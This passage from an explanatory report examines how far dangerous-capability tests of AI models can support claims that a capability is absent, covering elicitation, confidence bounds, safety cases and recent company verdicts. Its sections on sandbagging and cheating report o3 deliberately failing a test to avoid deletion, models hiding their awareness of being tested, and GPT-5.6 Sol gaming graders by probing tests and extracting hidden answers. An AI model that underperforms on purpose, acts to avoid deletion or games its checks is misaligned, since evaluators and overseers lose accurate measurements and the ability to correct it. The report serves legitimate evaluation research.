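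Researchers can also test the elicitation techniques. In *The Elicitation Game*, they trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, then tried to recover it by other means. Since they knew the ability was there, they could tell when a technique had failed. An evaluator with a new commercial model doesn't know in advance what it can do, and the paper notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after release.

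Thorough elicitation takes time. In 2024 AISI estimated that the most intensive testing could take several weeks. Automated tests could take only a few days, but gave little confidence that they had found a model's best performance. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers get only days with a model before its release, which may leave them time for little more than the automated tests.

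### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

More tools and computing power will not help much if a model is sandbagging, which means it performs below its ability on a test because it is not trying. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, which may not affect its performance.

There is experimental evidence of sandbagging. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts one case in which the model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. According to OpenAI, the finished o3 misbehaved in a minority of runs of this kind of test, about 11%, up from under 2% at an earlier stage of training. The note gave the model a reason to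 fail, which ordinary capability tests do not, but a capable model might still work out for itself that a high score on a test about weapons would bring restrictions.

The same collaboration published the best-known measurement of evaluation awareness in September 2025. During an experimental part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment tests look for bad behaviour rather than ability. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the same measure stayed at zero throughout on capability tests, which in this case were hard engineering tasks. On both kinds of test, however, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor its work, a broader habit that OpenAI calls "metagaming".

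These results show that training a model to solve problems can make it think more about how its work will be marked, even if the training includes no alignment tests. They don't show that o3 was recognising capability tests and failing them on purpose. The result for engineering tasks may not apply to tests about weapons, where a model has a more obvious reason to suspect that someone is checking how dangerous it is.

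Later measurements suggest that models have become better at recognising tests and less likely to say so. In AISI's testing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. O'Brien reports that it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

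Evaluators look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning and by changing the apparent stakes of the test. For example, in another version of the chemistry test, OpenAI told o3 that a low score would block its release, and the awareness did not increase significantly during training. Such checks can expose sandbagging when a model shows signs of it, but they can't establish that a model is doing its best when it shows none. Training a model not to have such thoughts could teach it only not to write them down. On one of OpenAI's alignment tests, metagaming fell from about 55% of responses to 3% by the time the company released o3, and bad behaviour almost disappeared. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped writing down its reasoning.

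### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A model can also score higher than its ability warrants. A test stops measuring the intended skill once a model can cheat on it. CSIS describes OpenAI's models cheating on a test in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

METR had already struggled with cheating in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it published on 26 June. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

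METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended enormously on how it scored those attempts:

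| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure correctly records that the model did not do the task, but the model might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming ability it did not demonstrate. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.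 METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different wording might have changed all three figures.

The choice of scoring rule changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer points out that, with a score of 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. With a score of 71 hours, it would have been well ahead of Opus 4.6.

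METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with METR, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

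This amounts to a relative capability assessment, and the argument is reasonable as long as the best existing models were well short of automating AI research. But the benchmark scores came from the developer, and a long-term trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it. METR didn't have a sound measurement of the time horizon, which would have been a good way to check.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour in its own use of the model and reported it. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

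## How much testing supports a claim that a capability is absent

Even if testers choose a good task and draw out the model's ability as well as anyone could, ten failures in ten attempts don't prove that the model can't do the task. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and a model with that success rate could be very dangerous. Before claiming that the capability is absent, testers need to know how high a success rate would be consistent with their results.

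### Absence as a statistical test

No amount of testing can show that a success rate is exactly zero, because a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts looks the same as one that never succeeds. Evaluators can only claim that the rate is below some level. In their 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided statistical test.

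The evaluator first chooses a threshold success rate, p0, then runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. The evaluator uses n and k to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the results. At the usual 95% level, a model whose true rate was above the bound would have k or fewer successes less than 5% of the time. The evaluator may claim absence only if the bound is below p0. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the rate might be too high.

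This puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence. Scientists more often assume there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. An evaluator who did the same could truthfully report no significant evidence that the model can do the task after three failures in three trials. Under the one-sided test, three failures support no useful claim, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

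A good test should also clear a model that is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold, p0, is 10% and the model's true rate is 1%. If the evaluator allows no successes, 29 runs are enough to support a claim of absence, but about a quarter of the time the model will succeed at least once and not be cleared. With 46 runs, the evaluator can allow one success, and the model is cleared 92% of the time. Statisticians call the probability of clearing such a model the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to establish it.

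Evaluators can save trials by testing sequentially. After each trial they compare how probable the results so far would be for a dangerous model and for an acceptable one, and they stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that, for a model that lacks the capability, this can cut the average number of trials by up to 40% without weakening the conclusion. The evaluators must fix the stopping rule in advance. If they run an ordinary test but stop when they like the results so far, they will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

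Testing several capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly declaring one absent. If a model is right at the threshold for five unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring absence, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is about 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. Each of the five tests is then allowed a 1% chance of error, so excluding a 1% success rate takes 459 runs without a success instead of 299.

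### What a run of failures leaves open

The arithmetic is easiest when the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large*

The short version is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026) says statisticians have used it since 1983, and applies it to tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

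Whether a given bound is reassuring depends on how often an attacker can try. The last column below assumes that the model's true rate is at the bound, and that an attacker makes 300 independent attempts:

| Runs, all failures | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | Chance that 300 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |
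| 2,995 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 3% |

After 299 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate per attempt is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of any success, the tester needs about 58 clean runs for every attempt the attacker can make. That is roughly 17,500 runs for an attacker with 300 attempts, and about 175 for one who can make only three because each takes months of laboratory work.

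Many existing tests are too small to rule out rare events. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, measures whether a model complies rather than what it can do, but the same mathematics applies. Kaur calculates that a model with a harmful response rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of completing a test of that size without a harmful response. The same result is much stronger evidence against a rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would give no harmful responses only 0.5% of the time.

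### Repeating the same task

These figures assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. That assumption is usually false when testers run the same tasks many times. A model that doesn't know a particular technique will probably fail every run of a task that needs it, so the thirtieth failure adds little evidence to the first few.

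Suppose an evaluator reports 300 failures in 300 runs, made up of 10 tasks attempted 30 times each. A standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, which depends on the number of runs per task, m, and on the correlation between runs of the same task, ρ:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8. The 300 runs therefore provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 6.6%. If the runs of each task were perfectly correlated, the evaluator would in effect have ten runs and a bound of 26%.

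The corrected figure is approximate because the design effect describes how dependence affects the precision of an average, which isn't quite the same as its effect on the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which directly describes how the success rate varies from task to task. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 3.3%. The two bounds differ by a factor of two, but with either one the evaluator can no longer claim a rate below 1%.

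When people do the testing, it also matters what counts as one attempt. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has made one attempt to draw out the capability. For a second attempt, the team has to start again with another expert or a new approach.

Readers of a published result often can't make these corrections themselves. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This supports an estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would do so. But readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

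Evaluators have a financial reason to repeat tasks instead of writing new ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run of one new AI model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI, cost $168. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a leading developer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. More runs on the same network are therefore much easier to buy than the variety of networks needed to support a general claim that a capability is absent.

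### How likely the test was to find the capability

A confidence bound describes how often the model succeeds under the test's conditions. The evaluator also wants to know whether the model has a capability that the test failed to bring out. Bayes' rule gives the probability of this by combining how plausible the capability was before the test with how good the test is at detecting it.

If, before testing, experts give each of 1,000 models a 20% chance of having the capability, about 200 of them would have it. A test that never produces a false positive and detects the capability 80% of the time would find 160 of those models and miss 40. Those 40 would make up 4.8% of the 840 negative results. If the test detected the capability only half the time, it would miss 100 models, and 11% of the 900 negative results would be wrong.

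More runs don't necessarily make a test more sensitive. If the testers left out a tool that the model needs, every run fails for the same reason. A second test helps if it can succeed where the first one failed, for example because another team builds its own tools. If two independent tests that each detect the capability half the time both find nothing, the probability that the model has it falls to about 6%, nearly as low as after a negative result from a single test with a detection rate of 80%.

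Whether 4.8% is low enough depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. If it would be 100 times worse, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. A 4.8% chance is odds of 1 to 20, so the developer should wait. A second independent test with an 80% detection rate would, if also negative, bring the odds down to 1 to 100.

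The calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, which is how often the test finds a capability that is present. To measure it, evaluators need to run the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. *The Elicitation Game* created such controls by hiding abilities behind passwords. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build these reference models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them. Even a measured rate will be too high if the new model recognises the test and holds back but the reference model did not.

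A high false-positive rate also weakens a negative result. Suppose one test is positive for 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. A negative result then reduces the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. Suppose a second test is also positive for 90% of capable models, but for 85% of incapable ones, perhaps because its tasks have a loophole. Five independent negative results from the second test provide less evidence than one from the first. A high detection rate on known dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a test useful.

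### AISI's simulated network attacks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. One is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack mentioned earlier. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

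The intervals below follow from these counts and from later ones on Zero Energy:

| Model | Range | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
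| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview could carry out the attack under AISI's conditions, but give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Results from another range were better evidence of improvement.

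Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The April version of the model never completed it, and the newer version did in three of ten attempts. AISI had warned in April that the failure didn't show the model was unable to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. A long task doesn't test an ability if the model never reaches the part that needs it.

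Whether evaluators see a capability at all can depend on a few runs. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 3% chance of failing all ten runs in a test of ten, but a 17% chance of failing all five in a test of five. The earlier data on The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues reused came from five runs per model. With only five runs, evaluators would miss the capability in a model as good as the April version of Mythos Preview about one time in six.

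On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a much harder range, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts of 12 and 11 and reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one run.

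Twelve runs were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably solve this range, but twelve failures would have been much less informative, because they would not have ruled out a success rate as high as 22%.

### A laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

Uplift is harder to rule out than a model's own ability, because the evaluator has to compare two groups of people, and people vary a great deal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier, the largest public one of its kind. They randomly assigned 77 novices to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

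The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the completion rate to about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

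The trial was so imprecise because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the low rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This analysis is more precise, but they designed it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

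Other results also point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them. Participants had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

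The trial is therefore compatible with no uplift and with a doubling of success, so it can't rule out a dangerous uplift if the threshold is a doubling of the completion rate. If the threshold is an increase of 15 percentage points, as in the invented biological example above, the trial probably does rule it out, because a standard calculation from the same counts gives an upper limit of about seven points. The results differ because doubling the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would add less than seven points.

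Even that narrower claim applies only to these people, tasks and models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to assemble, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. On the other hand, they had only four hours' training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for them to examine. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk, or of what people could do with newer models and better tools.

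### Detecting a capability as models improve

A finding that a capability is absent applies only to the AI system tested, and the next one may be more capable. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long evaluators might take to notice that AI systems have crossed a capability threshold.

They put danger on a single scale, in their examples from 0 to 10. The evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, which measures how readily the tests there detect a system that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. It can't be too high, because the model assumes no false positives, but it is usually too low. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, then:

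*chance of having missed the crossing = e^(−k × distance past the threshold)*

Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and a new system is at level 6. The chance that the evaluators have missed this is 61% if their tests have a sensitivity of 0.5, and 14% if the sensitivity is 2. If systems gain one level of danger per period, then on average evaluators with the weaker tests notice 1.5 periods late, when they notice at all, and those with the stronger tests notice half a period late.

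The results get much worse if the tests stop just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 beyond level 6, as it might if nobody had written harder tests. The evaluators with weaker tests then have a 40% chance of never detecting that the threshold was crossed, even when systems reach level 10. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%. Putting all the effort into the hardest tests, however, gives evaluators little warning as systems approach the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of ability and tests well above it.

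These numbers are only illustrative. Real capabilities don't fit on one scale, and real tests do produce false positives. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that it would be difficult to infer the sensitivity of actual tests from them. The model is more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for calculating how likely evaluators are to have missed a capability.

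A negative result can quickly go out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had reason to agree with AISI's prediction. No number of further runs on that model could have established how the next one would do.

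### What a larger sample cannot fix

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still covers only performance on the tested tasks with the testers' methods. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. AISI acknowledged that better software tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results on Zero Energy, Help Net Security reported. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. If a model had failed on Zero Energy, a thousand more failures with the same tools would have made the estimate for those tools very precise without supporting any claim about how the model would perform with better ones.

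An unrepresentative task causes a similar problem. Zero Energy is a small network kept entirely on a company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage their users' identities. A model might fail every time on such a network and still be good at attacking cloud services. Kaur shows mathematically that if the harmful cases are rare in the test but common in real use, a perfect test result places no upper limit on the real rate of harm. An evaluator can set a limit only by assuming something about how the test relates to real use.

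The mismatch can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Help Net Security lists several ways Zero Energy was easier than a real attack, including the lack of human defenders and a configuration error that let the models reach internal services from the start. The finding that the Astra models could solve the range still holds, but these differences limit what it implies about well-defended companies.

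Evaluators can look for evidence that a test is representative. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so a comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but no large public collection of real attacks appears to exist.

Statisticians are also trying to establish when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, show that when a model has to work in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how widely those environments differ. An evaluator has to specify the environments before applying a result like this, which is possible for a test of arithmetic but much harder when an attacker is free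 to choose the target and the method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. That seems right for claims that cover every possible method. An evaluator can still put an upper bound on a model's success rate at a stated task, with stated tools and a stated budget, and then test whether the bound holds when another team changes the tools.

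## From test results to a stated verdict

Suppose an evaluator has shown that a model succeeds at a hacking task less than 1% of the time. The developer needs to know whether the model is below the capability threshold, and answering that from the test result requires an argument. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, based on the claim that the model can't do the harmful task. Other safety cases assume that the model has the ability and rely on controls or on evidence that the model can be trusted.

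### The premises of an inability argument

The argument needs five premises:

- The evaluators have considered the right threats.
- The proxy tasks cover those threats, so a model that fails them would also fail at the real thing.
- The testers drew out at least as much ability as an attacker could.
- The results fall below the line between acceptable and dangerous.
- Nothing relevant changes after the tests.

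If one of these assumptions is false, the model may still be harmless, but the tests no longer show it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined most of them and asked which a developer could defend. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI.

The premise about threats fails if there is a route to serious harm that nobody thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to rule this out for ordinary criminals, if the evaluators know at least as much about possible attacks as the criminals do. Ruling it out for a state is harder, because a state has its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart see no good way to justify the premise for a model acting by itself, since the model may find routes that people don't.

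The proxy tasks cover a threat only if a model that fails them would also fail at the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't find new software flaws might still break into companies by tricking employees out of their passwords, so a test of finding flaws would wrongly clear it.

The premise about elicitation fails when someone finds a better way to use the model. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With another team's new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart use this case in their sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, to show how much a low score can understate a model's capability.

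The sequel also explains that to defend the premise, at least for misuse, evaluators would need to find more of what the model can do than an attacker could, though not everything. A developer can help by giving them a model without refusals and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. But someone who steals the model can also remove its refusals and fine-tune it. So an inability argument that depends on this advantage also depends on the developer's security, even though it is supposed to hold without safeguards.

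A score can fall on the wrong side of a threshold because of chance in a small sample, marking errors, or a badly placed threshold. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task may look safe even though it could pick up the missing skills from documents or examples that an attacker puts in the prompt.

Products also change quickly after testing. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had added appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A product like dots may give the model tools or working time that the original tests didn't cover, so somebody has to check whether the old results still apply.

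Developers who use today's results to predict the next model's abilities also have to assume that some weaker warning sign will appear before the dangerous ability, early enough for them to act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the sign and the ability could appear at the same time if they have a common cause, and that no one has a method for predicting the gap between them.

They propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and stop development when the justifications are inadequate. They believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so strict enforcement would stop a great deal of work. Someone who thinks that goes too far could still accept the requirement to publish, which would let outsiders see which assumption a verdict depends on most.

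### How doubts add up

A decision-maker will want to know how confident to be in the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work this out for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for building and judging safety cases.

The developer first sets out the argument, including assumptions that people usually leave unstated, so that each conclusion follows from the claims beneath it. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A defeater may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. Finally, the developer lists the doubts that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

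Barrett and colleagues applied this to an invented part of a safety case, which claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model on an attack that no one has imagined yet, so the argument relies on the developer noticing such an attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and taking the model offline within one more. It also relies on the claim that no new kind of attack in the past caused over $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection. Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument, and one of the defeaters they list is that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The argument also wouldn't work for a model that people can download, because the developer couldn't take it offline.

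For illustration, they gave the three claims about timing probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. The argument also needed four supporting assumptions, such as that no time would be lost between the steps. There are two simple ways to combine the numbers:

*product method: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

*sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]*

The product method, which assumes that the claims are independent, gave about 20% confidence in this small part of the case. The sum of doubts gives a minimum confidence that holds however the claims are related, but here the doubts came to more than 100%, so the minimum was zero. To be 95% confident in this part, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

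Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to justify for several reasons. Many are guesses about future events, such as how soon a monitoring team would notice an attack unlike any it had seen. The claims are also not really independent, since the same staff and budget may affect all of them. And a developer who states one more uncertain assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think that the absolute values mean little and that people should use them only for comparisons. In separate interviews with 19 safety practitioners, one had a positive view of quantitative methods and 13 had a negative view.

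Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the individual probabilities from a panel of language models instead of human experts, so that outsiders could reproduce the estimates. That would make the process more open, but several models can easily make the same mistake.

A high probability can also come mostly from what people believed before the test. One way to measure what the test contributed is to subtract the probability before it from the probability after. If experts were already 90% sure that a model lacked a capability and the test raised this to 92%, the test added two percentage points. A verdict that gives only the 92% doesn't show how small that contribution was.

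The same arithmetic applies to the five premises above. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that it has considered the right threats, 90% sure that the proxies cover them, 85% sure that its testers matched the attacker, 97% sure that the results fall below the line, and 90% sure that nothing relevant will change before the next test. If these are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 63%, even though the developer is at least 85% sure of each. Even if they are not independent, the chance is at least 57%, because the doubts add up to 43%.

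The other 37% is the probability that the argument fails to establish what the developer claims. It is not the probability that the model is dangerous, since a model might be harmless even if the testers missed some of its ability.

Even invented numbers can help a developer decide what to do next. Thousands of additional runs might raise confidence in the results from 97% to 99.9%, which would bring the total from 63% to 65%. Hiring a second team with its own tools might raise confidence in the elicitation from 85% to 95%, which would bring the total to 71%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method for comparisons like this.

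### Verdicts that companies have issued

Companies rarely set out their premises this way when they announce a verdict. The table lists some of their most important conclusions since 2025:

| Date | Model | Threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as reached |
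| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing these safeguards before it had a model that needed them. The evidence about Opus 4 came from uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red teaming, virology tasks and several other biology tests, according to a summary of *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), the report that Anthropic published with the two models.

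After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model could provide the kind of help ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the protections. Its policy didn't require it to determine this, because the stricter safeguards applied unless the company had established that the model was far enough below the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on the claim that the model lacked the capability, as in a one-sided statistical test.

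OpenAI worded its next two verdicts similarly. In September 2026 it called the February model the first it had "treated as" High in cybersecurity. That phrase describes how the company treated the model without stating what the model could do.

OpenAI changed its verdict on Astra within a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, and it published no scores. It still acted immediately, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical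 capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the evidence as "preliminary". By 1 September the company believed that Astra met the threshold.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench contributed less to the verdict than one might expect, because many of the answers might have been in its training data. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given but used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

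The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

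Irregular, the outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can reach Critical either by developing new attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI didn't say which condition Astra met, or how it weighed Irregular's result against its own. The two teams may have used different definitions of "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at once, which may have been more than Irregular allowed. Two successful attacks are strong evidence that Astra can defeat some well-protected products, but someone had to judge that this amounted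 to "many" systems. That judgement seems reasonable, since the alternative was to keep weaker safeguards on a model that had just broken into a browser.

The verdict had drawbacks for users too. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

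### What precaution gains and what it hides

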